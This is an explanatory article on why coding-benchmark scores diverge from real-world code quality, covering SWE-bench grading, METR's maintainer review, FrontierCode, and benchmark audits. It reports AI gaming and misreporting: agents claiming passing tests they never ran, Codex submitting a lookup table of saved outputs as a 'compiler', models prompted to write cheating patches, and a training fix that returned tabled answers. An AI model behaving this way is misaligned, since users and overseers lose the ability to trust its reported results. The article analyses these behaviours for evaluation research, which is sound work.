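# Benchmark scores and everyday behaviour of AI coding models: why they disagree, and how to measure working style and reliability

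## How a coding benchmark produces a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic method for grading the answers. AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models that write software, and they usually announce a new model with a short table of percentages. These percentages leave out things that programmers notice when they work with a model every day, so two models with nearly the same score can be very different to work with. Some models rerun the tests before they stop, while others report success without having run anything. Some rewrite a whole file where others change three lines.

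Much of the field still uses a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine coding benchmarks in the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published with new models in autumn 2026. Three have SWE-bench in their names. Of the eight with enough information for analysis, seven report a pass rate, the share of tasks whose result the grader accepts.

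### One task, from bug report to pass or fail

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. Like most open-source projects, it keeps its code in a public repository on GitHub, where users file bug reports ("issues") and contributors propose changes ("pull requests"). A maintainer reviews each proposal and either merges it into the code or rejects it.

A matplotlib user reported a problem with `subplots`, a function that lays out charts in a grid. Its `sharey` argument controls whether the charts share a vertical axis. Programmers often write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and the user expected that to work here, but `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)` stopped with an error listing four permitted words. A contributor fixed the bug and changed the project's tests to cover it, and a maintainer merged the fix.

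Jimenez and colleagues made a benchmark task out of that episode, and out of 2,293 others. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched the test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. The record for each surviving task, as the SWE-bench documentation lays it out, holds the text of the issue, a pointer to the code as it stood before the fix, and the human fix itself. A set of code changes like this fix is a *patch*, and the human-written one is the *reference patch* (SWE-bench's own word is "gold" patch). The record also holds the new tests and two lists of test names:

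- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in. They check that the bug is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after. They check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

The matplotlib task is fairly typical, with one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test, 51 pass-to-pass tests and a reference patch that changes about 15 lines.

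The model under test gets the issue and the old code. It does not get the tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. That post announced a 500-task subset screened by human programmers. In 2023 a model typically received the issue with a few relevant files and wrote its patch in one go. Models now work as *coding agents*, issuing a command, reading the output, and repeating this until they stop or run out of budget.

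The *harness* is the software that runs this loop. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and supplies the instructions, tools and limits. An early example, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), gave the model special commands for searching a directory, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. It also rejected edits that contained syntax errors and prompted the model to try again. The research group Epoch AI describes a simpler harness on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It gives the model a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches, inside a container with no network access. Epoch also deletes the project's later history from the container, because otherwise the model could look up the human fix.

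To fix the matplotlib bug, an agent might search the code for `sharey`, open `gridspec.py`, and run the user's line to reproduce the error. It might then edit the condition that rejects the number 1, run the line again, run the existing tests for `subplots`, and stop. One such attempt is a *run*, and the recorded sequence of commands and outputs is its *trajectory*. The agent's patch consists of the code changes present at the end of the run.

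The grader then does the following:

1. It restores the code to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with the two lists.

The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test result or a patch that will not apply counts as a failure.

Jimenez and colleagues print a solution to this task by Claude 2, a 2023 model that worked without an agent loop and was given the right file in advance. Claude 2 widened the condition to also accept `sharey == 1 or sharey == 0`, and did the same for `sharex`. All 40 tests passed. The human-written reference patch instead treats any value that is not text as true or false, and removes an old warning about integers. Jimenez and colleagues found it more concise and readable. Given the value 2, the reference patch shares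 the axis, while Claude 2's patch still stops with an error. None of the 40 tests checks this case, so both patches get full marks.

The *solve rate* (some papers say "resolve rate") is the average of these marks. If a benchmark has $N$ tasks, and $s_i$ is 1 when the patch for task $i$ passes and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{solve rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The score depends a good deal on the harness as well as the model. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks with two harnesses. It solved 11% of them with a bare command line and 18% with their purpose-built commands. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, therefore treat the *agent stack* as the thing under test. The stack consists of the model, its harness, its reasoning-effort setting (how much computation the model may use for thinking)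 and its other parameters. To address the problem, the maintainers of the SWE-bench leaderboard publish a separate table in which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

### What the average leaves out

Marking each task 0 or 1 hides differences in the quality of the work, especially among failures. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome. Of these, 110 solved their task, 471 had no effect on any of the tests, and 436 left the bug in place and broke something that had worked before. The solve rate counts both kinds of failure as 0, although a maintainer would much rather receive a harmless patch than a destructive one.

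Patches that pass also differ in ways the score doesn't show. The grader runs only the test files that the human contributor edited, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. It also doesn't check how the code is written. On a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude 2 passed with a patch that included its own function to convert a data type, although the library already had an option for that. Maintainers would quite often reject such patches.

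The trajectory does not affect the score. An agent that found the cause of a bug and an agent that tried edits until an error message went away get the same mark if their patches pass. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agent stacks with nearly equal solve rates and found measurable differences in working habits in every pair. The agent's closing message does not affect the score either. An agent that ran no tests can state that they all pass without lowering its score. This is a serious omission for users, who often read the closing message first and sometimes read nothing else.

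A second run of a benchmark may solve different tasks even if the total score barely changes. Suppose an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$. Its expected solve rate is the average of the $p_i$. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has an expected solve rate of 50%, and so does an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task. Comparing their total scores over repeated runs hardly helps to tell them apart. On 500 tasks, the first agent would score 250 every time, and the second would usually score within about 11 tasks of 250. The difference is visible only in the results for each task across runs. When Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the overall score changed little, but individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved.

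### Capability, style and reliability

Here is an invented example. Agents A and B each solve 60 tasks out of 100, and both solve the matplotlib bug.

Agent A reproduces the error, reads the function and the places that call it, changes two lines and runs the whole test file. It reports what it changed and that it has not run the rest of the project's tests. Agent B changes the first line that mentions `sharey`, tidies up two unrelated functions nearby and runs nothing. It reports that the bug is fixed and everything works, which happens to be true.

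When both agents repeat the benchmark, each again solves 60 tasks. A's 60 include 57 that it solved the first time, while B's include only 41.

The equal scores are evidence about *capability*, which is whether an agent can do a task under the conditions of the test. *Style* is how an agent tends to work, whether or not it succeeds. A checks its work and stays within the request, while B does neither. Style is not good or bad in itself. A's habits take time and money, and many people would prefer B for a throwaway script. *Reliability* is whether an agent behaves consistently from one day to the next and whether its reports of success can be trusted.

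These properties surely influence one another. An agent that never runs the tests will presumably miss some mistakes it could have fixed, and so solve fewer tasks. But none of the properties can substitute for another. An agent that solves a very hard task once in ten attempts is capable of solving it, but not reliable. An agent can also be consistent but useless for a task, if it fails in the same way on all ten attempts. Long, careful-looking trajectories can end in wrong patches. Each property therefore needs its own measurement, and the solve rate is the wrong measure of style and reliability, however good the tasks are.

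### When a score supports a claim about everyday work

Even as a measure of capability, a solve rate describes only one agent stack on one set of tasks. People want to use it to support broader claims, such as "this model is better at programming". The *validity* of such a claim depends on how well the evidence supports it. Berndt and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they analysed use one or two numbers to measure a broad notion such as "software engineering capability". In several cases they had to infer what the benchmark was meant to measure because its creators had not said. They add that this does not make any of the benchmarks invalid, but the broad claims still need evidence.

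A score predicts performance in daily work to the extent that the benchmark's tasks, conditions and grader resemble that work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the tasks in the screened 500-task version, which was later found to have faults too. Annotators had judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. About 87% were bug fixes, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature in a company's private code from a vague request.

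Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that a benchmark harness is usually nearly bare. A working team adds instruction files, in-house libraries and a dozen extensions, so a model that does well in one setting may do badly in the other.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested directly whether higher scores go with more finished work. When a US government order cut off access to one model for 19 days, Hua found no significant change in the share of its users' pull requests that were merged within a week. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because more than 90% of those pull requests were merged either way, which left little room for a better model to raise the share. Also, in a sample that Hua examined, nearly all the pull requests had been merged by the same people who opened them.

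The benchmark grades a patch by a fixed list of tests, while in most established projects a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to accept the patch.

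## Patches that pass the tests but fail human review

A passing test shows that the code works for one input that a programmer chose in advance. People infer that it works for similar inputs too, which is reasonable if the tests are many and varied, but SWE-bench usually has a single test for the bug. The older tests can catch new bugs in the rest of the project, but only in the parts they cover.

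A maintainer who reads the patch can notice problems that the tests miss, such as the unhandled value in Claude 2's matplotlib fix, or changes to a file unrelated to the issue. Tests cannot detect some faults because the program behaves the same with or without them. Maintainers still care about these faults because someone will have to read and change the code later, and messy code tends to get worse as changes accumulate.

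### METR's blind review

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often a maintainer would reject a patch that passes the tests. It asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. Two of the four work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' solve rates on those 95 are close to their rates on the full set.

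The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code. METR did not tell them which pull requests came from a model, but concedes that they may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember the real fix.

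The reviews differed from normal practice in two ways. Most projects use continuous integration, a service that runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. These checks did not work on the old versions of the code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed an automatic grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favours the models, since a maintainer would often reject a real pull request for missing tests alone.

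The main analysis uses the 265 patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

### The adjustment by a human baseline

Code review is partly a matter of taste, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To estimate how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They judged the average one to be about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so presumably many of the rejections were over small points.

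METR then divided each model's merge rate by this human baseline. If $m$ is the share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the model's patch, and $h$ is the share of human patches that they accept, then

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{m}{h}$$

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%. The solve rate doesn't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

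On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the solve rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23% of all tasks, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The percentages above put that share at about 60% before adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

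Dividing $m$ by $h$ gives the share $q$ of a model's patches that deserve merging, provided that reviewers accept a deserving patch with probability $h$ and never accept an undeserving one. In that case, $m = hq$. If reviewers also accept some undeserving patches, the adjusted rate $m/h$ overstates $q$.

The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 human patches. Chance alone could plausibly have moved the 68% by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this. A baseline of 55% would shrink the average gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. So the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. It also appears in each project separately, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may reflect that person's strictness rather than the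 project's standards.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers recorded the main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly solve the issue, even though they passed its tests. Others solved it but broke something else. The mildest category was code quality, which covered patches that were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. Maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Opus 4 had still improved, because on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

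GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of passing patches in the sample (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half of the time. Judged by the tests, this was 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Opus 4 and 50 for Sonnet 4.5, but judged by the maintainers' decisions it was only 2, 4 and 8 minutes respectively. The maintainers' decisions therefore put Opus 4 ahead of GPT-5, though a two-minute difference should not carry much weight. The estimates are shaky because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

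If the gap is growing, rising benchmark scores increasingly overstate progress. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the solve rate. This evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR calls the finding only suggestive.

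The study does not show that models are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. The 68% for human patches is not comparable to the models' scores, because those patches had already been through review once. METR also says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Several generations have followed, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score is not a reliable way to estimate how many of its patches maintainers would accept.

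### The pilot of August 2025

METR's *Research Update* had made the same comparison on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's work passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

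Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, however. The other 11 would have scored zero anyway, so the evidence about undeserved passes comes from those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four fit to merge, and an average of 42 minutes for each of the 15.

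One task asked for a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one character even if the computer stores it as several. The agent's function counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero, which is impossible. The branch for that case never runs, so it can't make a test fail, but a reader will waste a moment wondering what it's for.

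The pilot's zero can't be compared directly with METR's 2026 figure. Reviewers in the pilot counted missing tests and documentation against the agent, while METR told reviewers in the later study to ignore missing tests. The pilot's tasks were also much bigger, with human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample. The pilot's reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew they were reading an agent's work. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what is wrong with agent patches that pass the tests than of how often maintainers would reject them.

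### Security patches that stop the crash

SWE-bench grades a patch with the tests that came with the human fix. Many benchmarks for repairing security flaws use a check that is easier to pass. A report of a security flaw often includes a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash. The grader runs that input on the patched program and gives credit if the program no longer crashes. Some graders also run the project's existing tests.

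*PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs. It also warns that a passing patch may suppress only the crash that the grader looks for, or break legitimate uses of the program, and that agents may have memorised the published fixes.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) measured how much the choice of check matters. Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust, and graded each patch in four steps. The program had to build, then run on the crashing input ten times in a row without crashing, in case the crash was intermittent. It then had to pass the project's existing tests and, finally, the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

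The worked example is `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. PHP decided whether to treat both endpoints as text by adding up numeric codes for their types. Some mixed pairs were mistakenly treated as text, and the program crashed. The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch raises an error if the code is about to read an endpoint as text and either endpoint isn't text.

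Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, converting the text `'0'` into a number. The developers' fix allows this, while the defensive patch makes the call an error. The developers had added a test for this call, and it is the only one of the four checks on which the two patches give different results.

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs in the same harness:

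| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developers' tests. Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so they were little help in finding the 33 failures. This is a concern for security work, where people may stop looking for the cause once a patch hides the symptom.

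Between the first model and the last, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 points, and the rate of stopping crashes rose by 12.5. These figures come from Le and colleagues, but they contradict the paper's claim that the pass rate improves much more slowly. Newer models were getting better at real repairs, though from a much lower starting point than for stopping crashes.

Small changes to the setup mostly affected the easier check, which was whether the patch stopped the crash. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. On the Go bugs, showing the agent the code that triggers the crash raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95% and the pass rate on the developers' tests from 42%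 to 48%. Each condition is a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

A patch that fails a developer's test is not always bad either, because the test may accept only one of several reasonable behaviours. Still, the study fits well with METR's. Le and colleagues found a large gap between stopping a crash and passing the developers' tests, and METR found another between passing such tests and satisfying a maintainer. The gaps come from different tasks and models, so adding them together would be a mistake.

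### FrontierCode

Human review is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to have maintainers write down their criteria in advance so that a computer can apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The prompts are deliberately short and come with the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

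For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria, and the benchmark checks them by several methods:

- Hidden tests check that the patch works. Where a correct solution might use different names from the ones in the tests, a language model first adapts the tests (or the code under test) to fit.
- Ordinary commands run the project's build, its existing tests and its style checks.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug.
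- A scope check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. Sometimes a language model also checks that the changes stay within, say, one function.
- A model judge (a language model used as a grader) reads the patch for qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a *blocker*, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, which is merely desirable. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score works roughly like this:

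$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the weights for a task add up to 10. A patch that meets every blocker and misses only a readability criterion of weight 2 scores 80%, while one that misses a blocker on scope scores 0 even if it meets every other criterion.

One task shows how demanding a blocker can be. It asks the model to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it everywhere the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical for now, so a test of the output would pass. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the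 first line of each of these warnings will go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores 0, though another maintainer might have let it through with a comment.

To find weak criteria, each author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then checks that a valid but unusual solution passes. Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% improvement in accuracy, but the figure is hard to interpret. They describe it in one place as a reduction in undeserved passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro (a harder benchmark that also grades by tests), and in another as covering all grading errors and several benchmarks.

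Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, keeps this method and raises the standard. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition also gave more weight to requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the patch should fix both. Cognition calls this "thoroughness", though it describes the finished patch rather than how the agent worked.

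| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

These eight models score within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the criteria at once, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from stricter review and how much from harder programming.

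Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 49.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon in the same comparison, which Anthropic compiled. The conditions were not equal, because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at its second-highest.

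The 49.1% score is an average in which a patch that fails any blocker gets zero and the rest get up to 100%, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least 49.1% and probably higher. The score doesn't measure how many patches maintainers would merge. Lu and colleagues assert that maintainers would merge the patches that clear every blocker, but they don't report a blind review like METR's to confirm it. Part of the grading also depends on model judges, which make mistakes.

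Claude Opus 4.8 scores much lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, which is graded by tests, but most of that gap may come from the selection of tasks rather than the difference between tests and review. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the model at 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.4% on FrontierCode. The 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode's first version. On all 150 tasks, with the same kind of grading, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. METR's design avoids this problem because maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests.

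Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private so that their solutions don't end up in future models' training data. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the criteria are fair.

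## Flawed, leaked and practised-for tasks

A solve rate can mislead even someone who only wants to know whether patches pass their tests. The score is too low if the tests reject correct work, and too high if they accept incomplete work or if the model remembers the answer or can look it up. Training aimed at the benchmark's format also raises the score, sometimes without making the model better at other kinds of programming. One benchmark can have all of these faults, and they affect some models more than others.

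### Tests that reject correct work

The contributor who wrote the tests in a SWE-bench task wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause of the slowdown. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

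In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific details of the original fix. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type hints to diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. For example, the tests for one task from the algebra library SymPy cover three issues that the original human patch fixed, but the task describes only one of them.

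The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with larger tasks from the data company Scale AI. In July 2026 it retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents repeatedly investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers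 examined each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

One of the broken tasks concerns a function that writes out entries in a table of contents. The description specifies the exact format, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

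Agents can still pass some broken tasks. The agent-assisted review classed 4.1% of the benchmark as having tests that check too little, which makes a task easier. That leaves about 23% of tasks on which correct work might fail. If no agent could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. It must have passed some tasks whose descriptions didn't give enough information, perhaps by guessing the expected behaviour from the surrounding code or by knowing the original fix.

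### Tests that accept incomplete work

The engineers in OpenAI's audit said overly lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. People and agents evidently disagree about how much a test should cover.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests only cover what happens when something goes wrong. A patch can therefore pass even if its read function always reports failure and its write function does nothing.

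Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or discarded 480 of them:

| Main fault | Effect on the score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | Too low | 141 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Too low | 15 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | Too low | 247 |
| Tests check too little | Too high | 34 |
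| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | Too high | 22 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

The third row is inflated because many of those repairs only narrowed the set of tests the grader runs. Without that row, faults that lower scores still outnumber those that raise them by 156 to 56.

An audit by the startup Datacurve had similar results. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a model judge the patches. The tests wrongly rejected 24% and wrongly accepted 8.5%. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark at the time, and a model judge can also make mistakes, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

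Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how easily a wrong patch can pass by asking language models to cheat. The models saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the start of the reference patch, and had to write a patch that passed without solving the problem. Rajan then compared how each passing patch and the reference patch behaved on a range of inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. On many of those tasks, the two patches differed only on inputs that the issue doesn't mention. On about 22% of all the tasks, though, Sonnet 5.5's passing patch behaved differently on a case from the issue itself.

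These rates are for a deliberate attacker, and an ordinary agent does much less harm. But developers also use such tests to select training data, and mistakes the tests miss get passed on to the trained model. Rajan examined 873 trajectories that had passed their tests, taken from the training set for the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. A model judge found that 6.9% contained wrong fixes. One of these fixes checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

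### When the agent can see the tests

SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent. But in everyday work, an agent can usually run the project's tests and keep editing until they pass, so its code may suit those tests and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the extent of this problem.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, each of which asks for a complete program, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly try one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of tests that the program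 passes, then

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The most extreme result came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, so $\Delta$ was 97 points.

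In the same attempt, Codex had also written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A search program was generating many versions and choosing between them by visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table. A person who accepts whichever version passes the most tests would make the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means earning the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The name is too harsh for most cases, because deliberate tricks were rare in the programs they inspected. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is bad engineering but not necessarily cheating. Even the real compiler had a gap of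 10 points.

The gap still matters to anyone who relies on tests passing. Nearly all the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. The worst gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only part of the variation. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the compiler task by 25 points.

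### Answers in memory or within reach

Another problem with public benchmarks is that their answers are public. The human-written fixes are on GitHub, and AI companies train models on GitHub code, so a model may have seen the answers before it is tested. Researchers call this *contamination*.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination can therefore hide the effect of overly strict tests, because a model that has memorized the fix can pass a test that a competent programmer who hasn't seen it would fail.

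OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of prompting per task. All three reproduced details from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but didn't count the affected tasks, so the audit shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added.

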